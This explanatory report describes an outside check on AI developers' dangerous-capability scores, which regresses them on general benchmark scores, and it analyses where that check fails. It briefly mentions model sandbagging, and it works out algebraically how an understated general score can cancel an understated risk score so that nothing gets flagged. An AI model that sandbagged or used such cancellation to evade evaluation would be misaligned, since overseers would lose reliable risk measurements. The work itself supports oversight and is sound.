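# Independent and Developer-Reported Benchmarks in Checks on AI Risk Scores

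## Checking a risk score against general benchmarks

Companies that develop large AI models test each new model before release and publish many of the results in a document called a system card. Some tests measure general ability, such as programming or mathematics. Others measure whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Companies cite these danger tests when they argue that a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders can seldom repeat the danger tests, but they can compare the scores with the model's general scores. Models with high general scores tend to have high danger scores too, so low danger scores for a strong general model are a reason to look more closely at how it was tested.

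Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is one such case. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his review *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 162.1 on Anthropic's own index of general capability, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 161. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block work in areas such as cybersecurity, and gives Mythos 5, without those safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are therefore nearly equal on the general index.

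The cyber results looked different, with Mythos 5 well ahead of Opus 5. One test gives a model 250 trials at turning crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to mount an attack). Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 trials (88.4%), Opus 5 in 131 (52.4%) and the older Opus 4.8 in 22 (8.8%), according to figures that onyxdigital's *It was in the system card* copied from Anthropic's document. On OSS-Fuzz, an in-house test in which the model must find and exploit a flaw in fully patched software without hints, Mythos 5 reached the top score on 13 targets and Opus 5 on 4. When Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1, it again reported a substantial lead over Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests.

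Anthropic's system card described Opus 5 as "a general-purpose model not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and SecurityWeek reported that the company presents the gap as deliberate. This may well be true, but a reader of the system card has little means of telling, because Anthropic calculated the index, ran the exploit tests and supplied the explanation. Outside Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Opus 5 and, as Mowshowitz relates, found it only modestly worse than Mythos 5. That sounds like a smaller gap than 52 against 88, but AISI used other tests, and Opus 5 also came close to Mythos 5 on two further exploit benchmarks in Anthropic's own card. How odd the cyber results look therefore depends a good deal on which test one picks.

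### General benchmarks and danger tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. General benchmarks test ordinary skills. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Developers publish general benchmark scores with every release. Outside groups also publish scores, since many of the tasks are public and anyone with access to the model can run them.

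A danger test measures a skill that an attacker would want. A model's result on it is the risk score, and a higher score means a more dangerous model. Many danger tests are not benchmarks. Companies also ask experts to probe the model, or run trials in which people attempt a task with its help. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks make up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers this the only type of test that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. A check that needs comparable numbers from many models can therefore cover only part of what a developer reports about biological risk.

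Developers usually run the tests for dangerous capabilities on their own models. Governments also run some, such as AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and its "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that the model tries to attack without human help. Private firms build others. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a new cyber benchmark from Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. It also describes similar efforts at Wiz and Vals AI.

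Whoever runs a test also has to choose a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and token budget (the amount of text the model may process) that the model works with. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the skill of the user. Two testers can therefore honestly report different scores for the same model on the same test.

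### The steps of the check

The check itself is ordinary regression, with the developer's report as the data point under suspicion.

1. Collect a general score and a risk score for as many models as possible, with every risk score coming from the same danger test. The general score is the predictor. It can be a single benchmark or an index of several.
2. Fit a line or a curve that gives the usual risk score at each level of general capability. A curve is better near 0% and 100%, where a straight line runs off the scale.
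3. Put the new model's general score into the fitted curve. The result is the expected risk score, which is what models of that general capability usually get.
4. Subtract the expected score from the reported one. The difference is the residual, and a negative residual means that the developer reported less danger than the curve predicts.
5. Compare the residual with the normal scatter of models around the curve. If it lies too far below zero, flag the report, that is, decide to ask the developer questions about it.

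With Mythos 5 as the only comparison, Opus 5's Firefox result has a residual of 52.4 minus 88.4, or minus 36 percentage points. Step 1 requires many models because a single comparison doesn't show how much scores normally vary. Mythos 5 may also be unusual, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put its predecessor, Mythos Preview, about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. Opus 5's score would not look suspiciously low next to that of Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 made six times as many working exploits.

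A flag is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove misreporting, because a large negative residual can have several innocent causes. The most obvious is specialisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models' actual scores with those predicted by a general index. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The paper treats this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills. No one has a motive to hide ability on GeoBench, so a residual should be larger than these before it counts as unusual.

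A developer may also suppress a dangerous skill on purpose. Opus 4.7, an earlier model, had better general results than Opus 4.6 but scored slightly lower on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities (73.1%, down from 73.8%). The blog post *Opus 4.7 two red bars* took these figures from Anthropic's chart. In its launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic disclosed that it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities. The lower CyberGym score is consistent with those efforts, but a drop of 0.7 points is weak evidence that they caused it, because the same chart shows a larger drop, from 83.7% to 79.3%, on BrowseComp, an ordinary web-search benchmark.

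The third cause is poor testing, and its effects are more harmful. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) pointed to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a Claude model on part of it, while METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable. Still, a developer that fails to draw out its model's full ability will report a low risk score in good faith, and the public will be as badly informed as if the company had lied, so a flag is worth following up whether or not the developer was honest.

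### From many benchmarks to one number

A single benchmark makes a poor predictor for long. Once most new models score near 100% it no longer separates them, and two companies may not have reported the same benchmarks in the first place. Schools have the same difficulty with pupils who sat different exams, and Epoch AI borrowed the solution from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind its Epoch Capabilities Index:

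performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Performance is the formula's predicted score for one model on one benchmark, between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability, which the index reports. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C, and a model should score 50% when C equals D. The slope, a, sets how fast the predicted score climbs as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the Cs, Ds and slopes together from a large table of scores, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

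Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI one of 0.21.

| | WeirdML (a = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at C = 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at C = 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at C = 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Rise in C that takes the score from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

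For the WeirdML entry at 140, C − D is −5.4. Multiplying this by 0.08 gives −0.432, and 1 / (1 + exp(0.432)) is 0.39. Over the same ten points of capability, the expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so an error in C changes the prediction more than twice as much on ARC-AGI.

The slope also affects whether a reported score looks unusually low. Suppose that two cyber tests had the difficulty and slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are not themselves danger tests, and that a developer reported 45% on both for a model with a capability of 150. The residual is −14 points on the shallow test and −27 on the steep one. Whether these residuals are unusual depends on how much scores normally scatter. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own noise level, s, and takes the standard deviation around an expected score p to be 2s√(p(1 − p)), which shrinks towards both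 ends of the scale. If s is 0.1 for both tests (an illustrative value), the standard deviations are roughly 10 and 9 points, so the score is 1.4 standard deviations below expectation on the shallow test and 3 below on the steep one. An outsider who flags anything beyond 2 would accept the first report and question the second. This calculation treats the model's capability, C, as exact, although Epoch AI publishes a margin of uncertainty for nearly every model.

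Ho and colleagues tested how well such an index predicts benchmark scores by fitting the same basic formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. R², the share of the variation in scores that the prediction accounts for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. In a harder test, closer to the risk-score check, they used the index to predict METR's time horizon, which is not among the 38 benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line predicting its logarithm from the index on about 60% of the models, then tested the line on the rest, where R² was 0.85. Single benchmarks generally predicted the time horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

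These are good figures, but METR's tasks are mostly software work, which general benchmarks already cover well. A test of virology or browser exploits may not follow the index as closely. The authors concede that no single number captures what a model can do and that they used one for simplicity. An outsider who builds the check on such an index should also exclude the danger test from it. Otherwise a low risk score lowers the capability estimate, and therefore the expected score, which shrinks the residual.

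### Where the idea comes from

Parts of the check have been around since at least 2024, mostly for other purposes. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, suggested that teams running specialised tests for dangerous capabilities might also run general benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Good scores on these, judged against other people's results, would be evidence that the team's prompts and software are competent, and that a low danger score is not merely the result of poor testing. The suggestion does not involve calculating an expected risk score.

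In November of that year, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) came closer to using the residual as a check. It argued that if larger models generally score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, a sudden drop or plateau in a larger model "should prompt caution and further investigation". Its concern was sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, rather than misreporting by a company. According to the paper, the argument requires capabilities that grow predictably with scale, an accurate account of that growth, and a series of models that differ only in size and computing power. The last condition is reasonable within one company but fails across companies, which differ in training data, methods and aims. An outsider comparing models across companies therefore needs more models and a wider allowance for scatter.

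A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's 2025 post wrote that companies try to do well on capability benchmarks and badly on risk benchmarks. The commenter proposed an agreed equivalence between the two, so that a model that scores high enough on capability benchmarks would also count as capable of what the risk benchmarks test.

The nearest thing to a published formula for the expected score is in Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Their quantity of interest is harmful uplift, U, which is how well people do at a harmful task with the model's help divided by how well they do without it. Trials with people take months, so the authors propose a regression that predicts U from public benchmark scores:

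U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is that score's weight, estimated from past trials. For a minor new version of a model, the forecast would replace the trial, and testers would run a real trial as a spot check or when the forecast crosses a set limit. The calculation is the same as in steps 2 and 3 above. Vaccaro and colleagues do not propose comparing the forecast with a figure that a developer has already published.

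Among government institutes, AISI comes closest to running this check. It estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles, and compares this with METR's figure for software tasks in general, which is every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI found that its estimate for the period before Mythos was close to METR's, at 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model it excluded. This compares two trends across the whole field, so a low result reported by one company would barely affect it. No regulator or institute appears to run the full check on developers' reports, although this is less certain for work under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

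## What the check can detect when one party supplies both sides

A developer that publishes both a model's general scores and its risk scores controls both numbers in the subtraction. If it understates both, the expected risk score falls along with the reported one, and the residual can look normal. Simple algebra is enough to work out how much a developer can hide this way and how much an independent general score would help.

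### The derivation

Let x be a model's true general score and y its true risk score, "true" meaning the score that thorough and honest testing would give. Across models the two are related by

y = a + bx + e

Here a is the intercept of the line and b is its slope, the number of points the risk score rises for each extra point of general score. The last term, e, is the model's departure from the line, which is positive for a model that is more dangerous than usual for its general ability. If the relation is a curve, b is the slope of the curve near the model in question.

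Suppose that the developer understates the general score by u and the risk score by v, so that it publishes x − u and y − v. An outsider who knows a and b then expects a risk score of a + b(x − u), which gives

residual = (y − v) − (a + b(x − u)) = e − v + bu

Understating the risk score by v lowers the residual by v, and understating the general score by u raises it by bu. When v = bu, the two effects cancel and the residual is e, the same as for an honest report. The published scores then look like an honest report on a weaker model, so better statistics would not reveal the understatement. If someone else measures the general score, u is zero and the residual is e − v, which includes the full understatement of the risk score.

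Careless testing can have the same effect. If a team's shortfall on the danger tests, v, happens to be b times its shortfall on the general benchmarks, u, the residual is again e. If the team runs the general benchmarks carefully but rushes the danger tests, u is about zero and v is positive, so the check can detect the shortfall.

### A numerical example

In this example, the line has a = −40 and b = 2, so a model with a true general score of 50 has an expected risk score of 60. Its true risk score is also 60, so e is zero. Across models, e has a standard deviation of 6, and the outsider flags any report with a residual more than two standard deviations below zero, that is, below −12.

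The developer reports a risk score of 45, so v is 15. With an accurate general score, the residual is 45 − 60 = −15, and the outsider flags the report. If the developer also lowers the general score from 50 to 48, the expected risk score drops to 56, the residual is −11, and the report passes. Any reduction of more than 1.5 points would have been enough to pass. Bringing the residual to zero would take a reduction of 7.5 points.

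An independent general score removes u but has its own error. Suppose that error has a spread of 2 points. The slope doubles it to 4 points of expected risk score, so the total spread of the residual is √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2. A flag set at two spreads moves from −12 to −14.4, and the residual of −15 is only just beyond it. The outsider could leave the flag at −12, but would then question nearly 5% of honest reports instead of about 2%. Averaging two independent measurements with unrelated errors works better, since it reduces the total spread to 6.6 and moves the flag back to −13.3.

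The discussion so far assumes that the true risk score falls exactly on the line. Real models scatter around it, and if a model is more dangerous than usual for its ability, some understatement of its score may not produce an unusual residual. If e and the measurement error are normally distributed, the chance of catching a 15-point understatement is as follows.

| General score used as predictor | Average residual | Flag at | Chance of a flag |
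|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's, accurate | −15 | −12 | 69% |
| Developer's, 2 points too low | −11 | −12 | 43% |
| Developer's, 7.5 points too low | 0 | −12 | 2% |
| Independent, error with a spread of 2 | −15 | −14.4 | 53% |

Even an exact predictor misses three in ten understatements of 15 points, because 15 points is not much more than twice the spread of ordinary scatter. The independent score does worse than an accurate score from the developer but better than one the developer has lowered by 2 points. It stays better than the lowered score until the spread of its own error reaches about 2.8 points. In practice, the outsider doesn't know which of the first three rows applies, which is the main argument for accepting a noisier independent score.

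### Errors from a common source

Questionnaire researchers face a similar problem. When one person answers questions about both a supposed cause and its effect, their mood and wish to look good can influence both sets of answers, which may then agree for reasons unrelated to the subject. Organisational psychologists call this common method bias. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, estimated its size from 233 correlations in 59 meta-analyses. When one person rated both traits, the correlation was on average between 1.6 and 2.5 times as high as when different people rated them, depending on whether the traits were desirable. Having the same person rate the two traits at different times generally made less difference than using different raters.

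The size of the effect is disputed. Podsakoff and colleagues cite scholars who think it exaggerated or even an urban legend, and their ratios vary widely between pairs of traits. The bias can also weaken a correlation or leave it unchanged. It strengthens the correlation when the errors are more closely related than the traits, and weakens it when they are less so. General scores and danger scores are already closely correlated, so a common source can't make them look much more related than they are, and the ratios from psychology probably don't apply to AI benchmarks. In both fields, though, comparing two figures from one source can't reveal any error they share.

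A developer that reports on its own model is in much the same position as a manager who rates his own organisation. *Subjective organizational performance and measurement error*, by Meier and O'Toole, warns that such ratings are prone to common-source bias. Epidemiologists face the same problem when patients report both their exposure and their illness. *Information bias of social gradients in sickness absence*, a Norwegian comparison of questionnaires with national registers, points out that related errors can seriously distort an association even when each variable is of good quality on its own. Similarly, in the numerical example, an error of 2 points in a general score of 50 would seem minor on its own, but it was enough to get the report past the check.

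The correlation between such errors can be substantial. *Lifetime body size and reproductive factors* compared what middle-aged women reported about their bodies with earlier measurements, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the errors in waist size and hip size. The usual remedy is to take one of the two variables from a separate source. Registers suit this because different offices usually collect them independently, for their own purposes.

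### Error in the predictor and the fitted line

The example assumed that the outsider knows a and b. In reality the outsider has to estimate them from the scores of earlier models, and random error in those models' general scores makes the fitted line too flat. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the standard result:

fitted slope = ρ × true slope, where ρ = variance of the true scores / (variance of the true scores + variance of the error)

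The factor ρ, the reliability ratio, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the general scores of the earlier models average 40, with a true spread of 6 and a measurement error of 2. Then ρ is 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9, and the fitted slope is 1.8 instead of 2. The fitted line still passes through the average model, so its error is largest at the two ends. For a model with a general score of 50, the expected risk score is 58 instead of 60, and the report of 45 has a residual of −13. The scatter around the flattened line is about 7.1, so a report is flagged only if its residual is below −14.2, and this one passes. The error therefore favors the strongest models, which matter most for safety, while the expected score for the weakest is slightly too high.

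Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, describes correcting the slope by measuring some of the subjects twice, estimating ρ from how well the two measurements agree, and dividing the slope by ρ. In his example relating fasting insulin to insulin sensitivity, this changed the slope from −0.43 to −0.57, although with few repeated measurements the corrected slope was much less certain. For AI models, another group could provide the second measurement by running the same benchmarks again. But the correction is valid only if the errors in the predictor are unrelated to those in the outcome. Berglund recalls that critics of a large study of salt and blood pressure doubted this assumption. The assumption is also hard to defend when one company has measured both scores with the same staff and software.

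Whether the outsider should correct the slope depends on how noisy the new model's general score is. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) found that medical prediction models lose calibration when they are fitted to one kind of measurement and applied to another, but that measurement error does not by itself spoil calibration. If the new model's score is as noisy as the earlier ones, the flattened line is right on average, because models that score 50 on a noisy test have a true average of only 49. When Luijken and colleagues simulated a predictor that was noisier in use than in fitting, with noise of between half and twice the predictor's true spread, the calibration slope fell from its ideal value of 1 to between 0.25 and 0.43, which means the predictions were far too extreme.

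Mixing sources can do more damage than noise does. Suppose that developers' published general scores run 3 points above independent ones, and that an outsider fits the line to the published scores but then enters an independent score of 50 for the model under suspicion. On that line, 50 is read as a published score, equivalent to an independent score of 47, so the expected risk score is 54. The residual is −9 and the report passes. In the simulations by Luijken and colleagues, a constant shift like this moved all the predictions in one direction without visibly affecting how well they ranked the cases, so a good ranking is not evidence that the sources match. To benefit from independent general scores, an outsider therefore needs them for every model in the fit.

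### Biases that all developers share

The check compares each developer with the others, and it can't detect a fault that they all have. If every developer understates its risk scores by an amount c, the published scores follow the line

y − c = (a − c) + bx + e

If all developers understate their risk scores by the same c points, the fitted intercept is c points too low and every residual is the same as if all the reports had been honest. In the example, if all developers understate by 15 points, the model's expected score is 45, the same as its reported score. This happens even if an independent group has measured every general score perfectly. A new developer that reported honestly would have a residual of +15, so its model would look unusually dangerous.

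Bias can weaken the check even if it affects only some reports. If one report in ten understates its risk score by 15 points, the line drops by 1.5 points and the scatter around it grows from 6 to 7.5. The threshold for a flag moves to −15, so a typical understated report, with a residual of −13.5, passes. An outsider can correct most of this by measuring scatter in a way that ignores extreme values. That would not work if half of the reports were understated, because the outsider couldn't tell which half was normal.

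Repeating the developers' tests with the developers' methods would not expose the bias either. *A toolkit for measurement error correction*, which draws on studies of diet, explains that repeated food records can't reveal a constant shift, because each new record has the same shift as the last. A high correlation between two sets of scores doesn't rule out such a shift, because correlation ignores constant differences. In the study of women's bodies, reported and measured waist sizes had a correlation of 0.74, but only 0.59 on a measure of agreement that also counts systematic error. Finding a shared bias requires measuring the dangerous capability itself, with more effort than the developers made.

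There is some reason to suspect such a bias. Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all failing to draw out their models' full abilities, and that they shared too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, has called current tests of whether models can do harm covertly "plausibly underelicited". Redwood says that METR broadly agrees with the companies that their assessments are reliable, but with less certainty. Good testing is also laborious. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that finding the best a model can do means helping it past incidental failures by hand, which is impractical across hundreds of tasks. These sources don't give a figure for c, but they suggest that the fitted line describes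 what developers usually report, which may be well below what their models can do.

### Tests that appear on both sides

The check is also less sensitive to understatement if the general index includes the danger test. Suppose the predictor is the plain average of ten benchmarks, including the danger test, and the developer understates only that test, by 15 points. The average falls by 1.5 points and the expected risk score by 3, so the residual is −12 instead of −15, right at the threshold for a flag. With four benchmarks in the average, the residual would be −7.5. In general, if the danger test makes up a share k of the predictor, the residual is e − v(1 − bk). Epoch AI's index is not a plain average, so the exact figures would differ.

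For some risks, it is hard to avoid overlap between the danger tests and the general benchmarks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises companies on the risk reports that laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice call for. As evidence of whether a model could automate AI research, it lists public tests such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder counterpart to the coding benchmark that developers use to advertise general ability. An outsider who checks that risk against a general index would have to remove the coding tests from the index. The remaining benchmarks would probably predict research ability less well, so scores would scatter more around the prediction and the threshold for flagging one would be further from zero. The overlap is smaller for biological weapons, where the danger tests concern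 laboratory knowledge.

### Who supplies which number

An outsider may get either score from the developer or from an independent tester, which makes four combinations.

| | Developer supplies the risk score | Independent tester supplies the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer supplies the predictor** | Residual: e − v + bu. A flag shows that the developer's numbers do not fit together. A pass shows only that they do, because v = bu leaves no trace. | Residual: e + bu, plus noise. A high residual means either an understated general score or a model that is unusually dangerous for its ability. |
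| **Independent tester supplies the predictor** | Residual: e − v, plus noise. A large understatement by one developer shows up, but an understatement common to all developers does not. | Residual: e, plus noise. It shows whether the model really is unusual for its general ability. |

An outsider who has an independent risk score hardly needs the regression to judge the developer's honesty. Subtracting the developer's score from the independent one gives v directly, including any part of v that all developers share, provided that both scores come from the same test on the same version of the model and that the independent tester has drawn out the model's full ability. The outsider can then use the regression to check whether a low score, such as Opus 5's on the Firefox test, reflects a real weakness.

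Using the developer's numbers for both scores takes an outsider the least work, since the system card contains them all. But a pass is then informative only if the developer had a reason not to lower its general scores.

### The opposing incentive

Most developers have a reason not to understate their general scores, because high scores sell models. To hide 15 points of risk in the example, a developer would have to report a general score at least 1.5 points too low and show customers that same score.

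If anything, commercial pressure pushes developers to overstate general ability rather than understate it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes how pursuing benchmark scores can favour tricks such as always guessing, which raises a model's marks on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at helping doctors. Models may also have seen the test questions during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this can inflate scores and that most developers do not currently track or disclose it. An inflated general score makes u negative, so a developer that exaggerates both capability and safety makes its own report look more suspicious. If the developer in the example overstates general ability by 3 points while understating risk by 15, the expected risk score rises to 66 and the residual is −21, well past the threshold for a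 flag.

The same effect applies to honest risk reports. If a developer reports its danger tests accurately but its general score is 6 points too high, the residual is −12, which is exactly at the threshold. A flag may therefore mean that the model is less capable than reported, so the outsider should ask about both the danger-test results and the general score.

The incentive to score well gives no protection when the model is not for sale. Delaney and colleagues note that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release, with little outside scrutiny. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. A company that reports on an internal model to a regulator has no customers to impress with it, and an outsider would struggle to get a general score from anyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that verifying developers'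 safety claims takes "deep, secure access to non-public information". The pressure to score well may not disappear entirely, though. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview but still advertised "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" in its system card.

It also fails when safety reports use different numbers from the ones customers see. The general index in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and one day after publication the company changed the wording to keep readers from confusing it with the public leaderboard. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose this index to make the model look weaker, but a company could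 lower such an index without changing any score that its customers compare. The reporting guide by Delaney and colleagues would allow in-house alternatives to public indices and expects regulators to receive fuller reports than the public, but a general score that only regulators see does not help a company sell its model.

The numbers may also come from different versions of the model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticizes most companies for reporting danger results from either before or after they add safeguards, but not both. If the general scores come from the model on sale and the danger scores come from a version that refuses dangerous requests, refusals account for part of the residual. The developer can then publish an accurate general score and a low danger score, and attribute the flag to its safeguards.

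A low general score can itself be reassuring. When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low partly because it found that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues would make the amount of reporting depend on how far a new internal model exceeds previous ones. Under such rules, a developer that understates general ability has less work to do and fewer questions to answer. The check can't detect this case, because u and v then point in the same direction.

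Developers also differ in how much they want low risk scores. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. Anthropic likewise described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. A company that relies on safeguards to justify a release has less to gain from understating a danger score. Its case depends on how well the safeguards work, which a regression of danger scores on general scores does not measure.

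## How far developers' scores differ from independent measurements

Independent general scores are noisier than developers' own, so using them is worthwhile only if the developers' scores are wrong by enough to matter. Only a few studies compare a developer's score with an independent one for the same model. Most cover general benchmarks, so they are better evidence about the general score, which is the predictor, than about the risk score.

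### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI made the most direct comparison, using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It compared its own scores with the published scores for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

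| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
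| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI ran a z-test, which divides the difference by the standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant at the usual 5% level. For GPT-5, the result is 1.2/2.2, or 0.55, and the largest values, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, are exactly 1. So none of the eight results is significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had inflated results by having a model answer each question many times and publishing the score of the most common answer.

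Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If a developer had overstated a score by 3 points and Epoch AI's standard error was 2.7, the difference would have been significant only about one time in five. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven differences average 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is 1.0, so the data are compatible with either no overstatement or an average overstatement of 3 points.

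An upward error of that size wouldn't help a developer hide anything, since it raises the expected risk score. Epoch AI lists other limits: it tested one model per developer, used a single benchmark, and had no way to detect a bias in its own method. It is also easy for different testers to get similar scores on GPQA, because the model picks an answer from a list, a program marks it, and the tester has few decisions to make.

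### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a much larger disagreement in April 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek and is open-weight, so anyone can download it. CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To rule out a fault in this set-up, it repeated the GPQA Diamond test and reproduced DeepSeek's published score.

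DeepSeek and CAISI still disagreed about how capable DeepSeek's V4 model was. CAISI reads DeepSeek's benchmark results as placing V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months before V4. CAISI's own tests placed it level with GPT-5, released about eight months before V4.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and says it committed to them before seeing the results. Two were held-out tests. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, an unpublished test built by CAISI in which the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult hacking challenges.

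| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
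| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning, held-out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI calculated the overall rating with a simpler version of the item response formula behind Epoch AI's index. In CAISI's version, each task has its own difficulty but all tasks share one slope. An extra 200 points on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so V4's odds are about a third of Opus 4.6's. The intervals are narrow compared with that gap, but they reflect statistical error and don't account for whether a different set of nine tests would have changed the rating.

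The gap in the table comes from three tests, where V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the hacking challenges, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. On the other six tests, V4 ranges from 5 points behind to 5 points ahead, and on average it is slightly ahead. If a developer published only those six results, the scores would be accurate but would make V4 look slightly better than Opus 4.6.

V4 does much better on the public SWE-bench Verified than on the unpublished PortBench, possibly because it saw the public tests, or something close to them, during training. But GPT-5.4 mini's score falls by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%, so the drop isn't unique to DeepSeek. PortBench may also just be harder for weaker models.

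### Objections to the eight-month figure

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism, most of it by Florian Brand. He traces the large difference in ratings to the same three tests. He objects that CAISI ran V4 on only a subset of the hacking challenges and extrapolated the rest, that nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI weights the five fields equally, and cyber and abstract reasoning have one test each. Applied to the nine tests in the table, this rule gives the three disputed tests half of the total weight.

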